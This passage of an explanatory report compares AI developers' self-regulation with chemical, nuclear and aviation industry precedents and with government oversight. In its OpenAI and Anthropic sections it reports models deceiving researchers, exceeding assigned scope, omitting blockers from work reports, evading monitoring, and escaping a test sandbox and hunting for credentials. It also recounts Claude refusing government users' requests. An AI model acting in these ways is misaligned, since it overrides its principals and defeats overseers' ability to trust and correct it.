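Outsiders can confirm some of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool whose developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the problem. In October, METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI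 told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The evidence of danger is strong, because OpenAI was admitting to embarrassing failures. The evidence of carefulness is weaker, because a company that cared only about money might also have stopped for 11 days to fix its security. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation. A pause of several months that let competitors catch up would have been much harder to explain by financial motives alone.

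OpenAI also announced only on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. A pause that outsiders cannot observe gives them little reason for confidence, and it gives competitors little reason to slow down too.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra that could do more work without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company cancelled the release after internal testing. The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

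OpenAI probably lost some sales and prestige by cancelling the release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only weeks earlier, along with two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

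Ordinary quality control could explain the decision just as well as concern for the public could. Businesses do not want to pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held it back. Fear of liability after the summer's break-ins is another plausible reason. A desire for publicity is less plausible, because stories about the model's faults are not an obvious way to attract customers. The public evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the faults were.

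On 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes the company's safety report as saying that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a section called "Blocker Deception".

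This is close to one of the faults OpenAI gave as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since a comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not settle that. OpenAI also added what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. But GPT-6.2 showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring. Mowshowitz therefore thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

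OpenAI was evidently willing to miss a launch date because of safety tests, but nobody outside the company knows what result would have made it wait longer.

### The decisions outsiders never see

In all these cases, outsiders know that the company held something back, but they rarely hear about the times when employees wanted to delay a model and managers released it anyway.

Suppose each developer in the worked example has to decide whether to withhold each of five dangerous models, and outsiders learn only whether it has ever withheld one. A careful developer that withholds 80 per cent of the time will almost certainly withhold at least once, but an opportunist that withholds 40 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of doing so too. An outsider who thought it 50 per cent likely that a developer was careful, and then learns that it has withheld a model, should therefore raise her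 estimate only to 52 per cent. If there had been a single decision, which she would have seen whichever way it went, the developer's withholding would have raised her estimate to 67 per cent. If opportunists withhold only 10 per cent of the time, she should raise it to 71 per cent instead of 89.

Karnofsky describes pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some decisions about whether to delay a release may never reach managers. If testers conclude that a model falls just below a threshold, the company can release it without appearing to have decided against withholding it.

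### Using a model that the public cannot

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write software or help build the next model. The company therefore gives up less by withholding it, since it keeps some of the model's most valuable uses and denies them to competitors. Some of the danger also remains when the model is used only inside the company.

The Decoder reports that before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model escaped from a secure testing environment, got onto the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. Another searched for passwords and other credentials that would have given it access to messaging services and source code. Anthropic reported that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did.

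Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of significant harm from Mythos Preview's own misbehaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers can choose to stay at home, and compares the public to passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine.

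Models may also be less safe before release than afterwards. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI acknowledges that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, so withholding the models from the public would not have prevented the attack.

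## How has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Frontier AI developers have policed themselves for only a few years, but other industries have much longer records. American chemical companies adopted a safety code that carried almost no penalties, and it did little to reduce their pollution. The owners of nuclear plants set up their own inspection organization alongside a federal regulator, and safety improved a great deal. Boeing's employees certified parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months.

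### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that this and other accidents damaged the chemical industry's reputation in the United States, where the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Except for those living close to a plant, people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accidents also harmed the reputation of more careful companies.

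In 1989, the main trade association responded by requiring all its members to adopt a code called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe or unable to control themselves. A code like this is therefore a sign that the public distrusts an industry, and adopting one is not enough to show that the industry can be trusted.

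Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, it called for companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied it.

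Some scholars expected the code to work anyway, because executives would embarrass laggards at meetings and companies would learn from each other. Others expected dirty companies to join to improve their reputations and then do nothing. King and Lenox could test this because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They used reports through 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

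Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, polluted more than comparable non-members when it began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report substantial progress while falling behind companies that hadn't joined.

King and Lenox warn against concluding that the programme made its members worse. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The code may also have helped indirectly, by drawing attention to the companies that had not signed it.

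Companies choose whether to join the programme, which could have distorted the original study's results. If those that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to reduce, the programme will look worse than it is. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried to correct for this by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For instance, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make its owner more likely to join, but would not directly clean up the same owner's plant in Louisiana. Even after this correction, the paper found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme, and in several versions of the analysis they did worse.

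The programme did better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the smaller reduction would save about 180 million dollars a year. One likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms neighbours.

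The association made outside certification of Responsible Care compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. Certifiers can only confirm that a company meets a standard, and by then the standard may have required little beyond the law. According to Quality Digest, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent in 2002, because regulation had caught up.

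### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its account, *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), explains how the inspections worked.

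At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and came just for that inspection. They spent two weeks on site, watching staff work and testing how operators handled simulated emergencies. INPO paid as well as the industry did, so it could hire people who understood reactors as well as the people who ran them.

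The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others there. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, although INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The other executives might then lend the weaker company some of their experts, since an accident at its plant could have ruined them all.

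Bad grades also raised a site's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly owned the company that insured their plants against damage and lost output, and that company could look at the grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equally thorough substitute or risk losing its coverage.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and that the industry had not created it to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research centre.

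The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job, and were not satisfied with the owner's response. INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

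*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the sociologist Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation of INPO's success. The utilities were hostages because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees argues that this shared danger helped them become a community with its own standards of responsible conduct, in which plant managers came to care what others in the industry thought of them. But Rees did not think the community could have managed alone, and King and Lenox quote his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

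According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the nuclear industry has greatly reduced emergency reactor shutdowns since INPO was founded, and cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, even though the nuclear industry's improvement was much larger.

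Inspections by the NRC and INPO have also failed together. In 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an emergency order to shut it down. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts that senior officials held off on issuing it, partly to protect the owner's finances. In February 2002, workers found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel, and INPO's visits had also failed to prevent the damage.

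INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, which probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors. But a family living beside a reactor cannot learn whether the plant got a 1 or a 4, and has to trust the NRC to act on what INPO reports. The arrangement is still in place, and INPO wrote part of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC published in May 2026.

### The 737 MAX

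The commission that admired INPO also admired how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used Boeing's engineers to help certify aircraft. This was a reasonable view in 2011. Major airline accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights had grown at least tenfold.

Airlines cannot fly a new aircraft model until the FAA certifies it, but the agency has too few engineers to check every part. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees check the design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but under a newer system called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose and managed them. An engineer might have to decide, for the government, whether to approve work that her own bosses wanted finished quickly.

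Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus had launched a rival, the A320neo. The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

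Boeing had evidence that MCAS was dangerous. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this result, and that no rule required it to.

After an 18-month investigation, staff of the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA for the 737 MAX crashes. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports their findings that in some cases Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf did not alert it to possible safety problems, and that when the FAA's own experts objected, their managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the aircraft was "compliant and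 not safe", according to Good Morning America.

Fortune (2020) points out that only the Democratic majority's staff drew these conclusions. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had decided in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and worth keeping. The two views are compatible, because the government can borrow a company's engineers without letting the company manage them while they work for the government.

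Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and it must review assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical features. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. A year later, a Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers said that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on people doing its work at Boeing.

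The FAA regulated the Boeing 737 MAX, but it trusted people on Boeing's payroll to help certify it. Passengers trusted the airlines, and the airlines trusted the FAA's certificate, so they were all relying on the company that the FAA was supposed to check. Boeing also had an enormous financial reason to avoid the crashes, which led American authorities to ground the aircraft for 20 months and cost the company around 20 billion dollars. That incentive did not make Boeing careful enough, probably because its managers did not believe that a crash was likely.

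### Could AI developers copy the nuclear industry?

Five conditions help explain why INPO did better than the other two arrangements. Three cases cannot prove that all five are necessary, but they suggest what to look for in AI.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Boeing and the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies share a reputation | Yes | Yes | Only partly, since Airbus could gain from Boeing's troubles |
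| Few companies | No, about 1,500, of which up to 160 were members | Yes, 26 | Yes, two dominant manufacturers |
| Somebody independent can see performance | Emissions, but not most of the code | Yes, through long inspections | Often only through Boeing's own staff |
| Real penalties | Expulsion, which the association never used | Grades, insurance costs, lost jobs | Yes, but mostly after the crashes |
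| A state ready to step in | Pollution law, but nobody to enforce the code | Yes, the NRC could close a plant | The power existed, but the FAA deferred to Boeing |

A catastrophe caused by one AI model could lead governments to restrict all of them, so frontier developers depend to some extent on each other's safety. But a lesser failure can help a competitor, because customers can switch developers, whereas a household in Philadelphia could not switch to a better-run reactor.

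A shared reputation can also lead companies to cooperate on the wrong thing. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying against regulation. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because it focuses exclusively on nuclear safety. A body that inspected AI developers would similarly have to leave lobbying to others.

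Frontier AI easily meets the second condition, at least for now, because there are only a few leading developers. But some of them are Chinese, and an American body could not compel them to join. The group could also change quickly, since a newcomer can rent computers or steal another developer's weights, whereas nobody can build a nuclear plant unnoticed.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on competition, which the table leaves out. Regulated utilities mostly served their own territories, so they lost nothing by lending each other engineers. King and Lenox give this lack of competition as one reason for INPO's success. AI developers are much more like Boeing and Airbus, and in Gan's model of the AI race, competing for a commercial prize can push companies strongly to hurry. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers watch its researchers for two weeks. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill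 report* raised similar doubts about an INPO for oil, because companies would worry about their secrets and cooperation among executives might break antitrust law. Congress could deal with the antitrust problem by authorising the body, as it has for FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor would ease the worry about secrets, but developers would then miss out on much of the learning that utilities got from visiting each other.

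Inspectors would also need to agree on what to measure. Nuclear plants regularly have small failures that inspectors can learn from, such as emergency shutdowns and leaks, and engineers broadly agree on what a well-run plant looks like. AI developers have no equivalent for the risks that matter most. A model may pass a test because it is safe, because the test was too easy, or because it recognised that it was being tested. Outsiders also cannot study AI developers the way King and Lenox studied chemical companies. That study was possible only because the law made every large factory publish its emissions in the same format. New York's incident reports are confidential, so they will not give outsiders comparable data.

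No industry body can yet give an AI developer a grade that affects its insurance or its chief executive's job. Developers could create such a body by contract without waiting for a new law, much as nuclear utilities did. A joint insurer would be harder to set up, because the nuclear industry's insurer covers damage to members' own plants, while the AI harms that most worry outsiders would fall on other people.

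The offshore oil industry offers the clearest evidence that state regulation matters. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that between 2004 and 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It attributes the gap to differences in culture and regulation. It also describes an American programme in which the largest investment banks volunteered for supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission but largely assessed their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

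No American agency has the power over AI that the NRC has over nuclear plants, and the federal government's tests before release are voluntary, as the banks' supervision was. The European Union comes closer, because the Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The FAA had stronger powers over Boeing, but they did not help while the agency got its information from Boeing's own staff and FAA managers sided with the company, a problem known as regulatory capture. A government's threat to use such powers is credible only if officials can find out for themselves when to use them.

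Timing is another difficulty. The chemical and nuclear industries both organised themselves after a disaster, and the nuclear industry was lucky that Three Mile Island frightened the country without killing anybody at the plant. An AI industry that waits for its own accident may have a deadly one, like Bhopal. INPO also had time to develop, because the reactors its inspectors revisited every two years changed little between visits. More than eight years passed between its founding and the dismissals at Peach Bottom that proved its power, and OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2 in less time than that.

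## Do governments deserve more trust than companies?

The nuclear industry inspected itself well partly because a federal agency could close its plants. The FAA had similar power over Boeing and still certified the 737 MAX. Giving officials power over AI developers therefore helps only if the officials use it competently and for the public's benefit, and a person who distrusts OpenAI may have equally good reasons to distrust the White House.

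### Companies and governments compared

| | Frontier developer | Democratic government |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests must it serve? | Its shareholders', which a public benefit corporation must balance against a stated purpose | The public's, though in practice its own voters come first |
| Who can remove its leaders? | The directors and whoever elects them | Voters on fixed dates, and legislators in extreme cases |
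| What must it disclose? | Whatever investors' law and the new AI statutes require | Laws, budgets and the reasons for many decisions, but little about military and intelligence work |
| Technical competence | High, at least on its own models | Uneven, since agencies compete with developers for staff |
| Speed | Hours or days to change a safeguard | Months for a regulation, often years for a statute |
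| Power to coerce | It can refuse service | It can fine, search, imprison and wage war |
| Can people leave? | Customers can, but other people it affects cannot | Only by emigrating |

Developers are more competent and faster than governments, but governments answer to more people. Governments need stricter controls than companies do, because citizens have to obey a government even after they lose faith in it, whereas customers can cancel a subscription.

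In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, protesting or voting, which he called voice. Customers mostly discipline companies through exit, and citizens mostly discipline governments through voice.

Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. When Nigeria's railways ran badly, the customers most likely to complain switched to lorries. The railways could count on public money, so losing these customers did them little harm, and they had fewer critics to answer. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI when the worried employees who went on to found Anthropic left and could no longer argue from inside against a hasty release. But a credible threat to leave can strengthen voice, as OpenAI's staff showed when they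 threatened to join Microsoft and got their chief executive back.

If a criminal uses a chatbot to paralyse an American hospital, a patient there who never subscribed to the chatbot has no subscription to cancel in protest. She doesn't elect the developer's directors either, but she can vote for the legislators who write the laws it must follow, which is a good reason to give them some authority over it. This argument doesn't cover everybody, because a patient in Nairobi whose hospital suffers the same attack can't vote in American elections.

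Voting is also an imprecise way to express a view about AI, because the same vote has to cover taxes, wars and schools. People also can't vote against a policy they have never heard of.

### Which part of the government?

Baier's point that people trust someone with something in particular applies to governments too. A person might reasonably trust a court to judge a lawsuit but not a spy agency with her messages.

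A legislature debates and votes in public, but few of its members understand AI. Courts hear both sides and publish their reasons, but they can act only after somebody sues, and judges often defer to the executive on national security. A regulator can employ specialists who study a company for years, though the company can use that time to win them over. Security agencies know more about cyberattacks and weapons than the rest of the government, but they do most of their work in secret. A president can act within hours and commands many of these agencies, so a bad president can do the most damage.

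The National Security Agency's collection of American phone records shows how differently government institutions can behave. A secret court approved the programme in 2006, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled, after hearing arguments in public, that the law had never authorised it. Congress voted to end it the next month. The appeals court and Congress corrected the failures of the agency and the secret court, but the correction took nine years and depended on a leak.

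### What governments can do that companies cannot

A government can impose the same cost on every company at once. In Gan's model of the AI race, this achieves far more than one developer's restraint. No developer has the authority to bind its competitors, and an agreement among the leading developers to slow down might break antitrust law.

Governments must also explain their decisions in ways companies need not. An American agency that wants to issue a regulation normally has to publish a draft, take comments and justify its decision. A court can strike the regulation down if the justification does not fit the evidence. OpenAI's directors did not have to give the public any such explanation when they dismissed Altman.

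No public vote could change who controls Anthropic, but elections can change government policy even when the people in charge would prefer otherwise. After the Democrats' victory in November 2026, for example, Representative Trahan began rewriting the leading AI bill.

### Reasons to distrust governments

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models partway through, and these took effect only in August 2025. An article in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that such delays are normal. It cites the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that technical definitions become outdated and that regulators' ambitions exceed their capacity. It also notes that the FAA was created about 50 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

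That example makes governments look slower than they were. In 1926, only 23 years after the first flight, Congress passed a law to license pilots and certify aircraft. The FAA later took over an existing system. But 23 years would still be far too long for AI.

Expertise is scarce partly because developers pay so well. A government can partly fix this by paying more, as the nuclear industry did when it paid its inspectors as much as plant staff. But legislatures rarely approve such salaries. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer later also has a reason to be lenient with it.

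Officials can also use a safety law for political purposes. An agency that decides which models are safe enough to release could delay a model because its developer criticised the president, or demand that a chatbot answer political questions the way he prefers. The company would struggle to prove the real motive, because officials can nearly always find a genuine safety concern to cite.

People also worry about surveillance, because AI could remove a practical limit on it. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informers to watch some 16 million people, and still could not listen to everyone. A government with enough computing power could have AI models read every message. The state also claims what the sociologist Max Weber called a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, so people cannot turn to a competitor for protection if the state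 misuses what it learns.

### How regulated companies capture their regulators

Even well-meaning officials may end up serving the companies they supervise. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new major airline since its creation in 1938. The existing airlines gained a great deal from this and had good reason to hire lobbyists, while each passenger lost only a little on every ticket and had hardly any reason to read about aviation policy.

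Sam Peltzman, another economist, refined the theory in 1976, arguing that politicians want votes as well as industry support, so they give companies only part of what they ask for. Two years later Congress began to phase out the board's control over routes and fares, which shows that capture can be undone, though in this case it took 40 years.

White House adviser David Sacks and investor Bill Gurley think the leading AI developers are attempting something similar. Olson reports that administration officials have repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture. Another investor, Gavin Baker, told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere in his September 2026 proposals, but that they would help Anthropic's business in the long run.

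Some evidence supports the charge. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, which is close to the control over new entrants that Stigler described. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. If it costs 10 million dollars a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of 10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with revenue of 50 million.

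Rules can have this effect even if nobody has captured the regulator. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied web technology suppliers after Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018. Websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers within a week. The market also became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google's share grew relative to its competitors'.

At least as much evidence shows that developers lobby to avoid rules. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill stricter than the one that later became law, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI's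 president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that campaigned against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked for SB 1047 to be weakened, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Its support for regulation could come from concern about safety or from a wish to burden competitors.

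The two charges are compatible, because a company can fight expensive rules and still welcome cheap ones that its rivals also have to follow. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry succeeds in weakening regulation. He and his co-editor David Moss warn against calling a rule captured just because a company benefits from it. They want evidence that the industry sought the change and that the change harmed the public.

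By that standard, the state laws are poor evidence for Sacks's view, because they exempt smaller developers from their heavier duties and so barely affect start-ups. An industry-wide slowdown is a better example, though whether it would protect the leading companies depends on the kind of limit it sets. A limit on how fast every developer could improve its models would keep the leader ahead, while a cap on capability would let competitors catch up, so the leader would find a cap much less attractive.

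### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, each claimed that the other should not have the final say over military AI. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit two of them, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Both limits were in the Pentagon's usage policy throughout. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military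 platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept both limits.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

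Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Eight civilian agencies issued orders to stop using Claude, most of them within hours. One was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which people may trust to judge reactors but which followed a presidential post when it chose its software.

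The Pentagon wrote its main justification, a four-page memo, after those announcements. Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in a brief that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

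### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

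| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
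| Position in early December 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 Act also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind.

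The courts also read the evidence differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military had it, could not see how the military used it, and could enforce its two limits only by contract. The Pentagon tested every new version before using it. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic could build restrictions into future versions through training. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". He cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. The best-documented one involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix that problem.

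Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the ruling lets the Pentagon tell any contractor to accept its demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security, which she did not believe Congress intended. Republican presidents had nominated all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines, although Trump had nominated both members of the majority.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while the rest of the government may use the model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. News outlets had reported no decision by 3 December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,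 expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should have decided?

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress can restrict how he uses the armed forces, and nobody outside Anthropic elected Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials who urgently needed an exception to one of its limits would have to call the company for permission. If his account is right, Anthropic wanted to make a decision that an officer might make in seconds, even though the company cannot see the battlefield.

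Anthropic could reply that it knew its model's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets by itself. He also argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. The phone records programme supports this argument, because officials believed for years that it was lawful. A promise to follow the law protects people less when the government interprets the law in secret.

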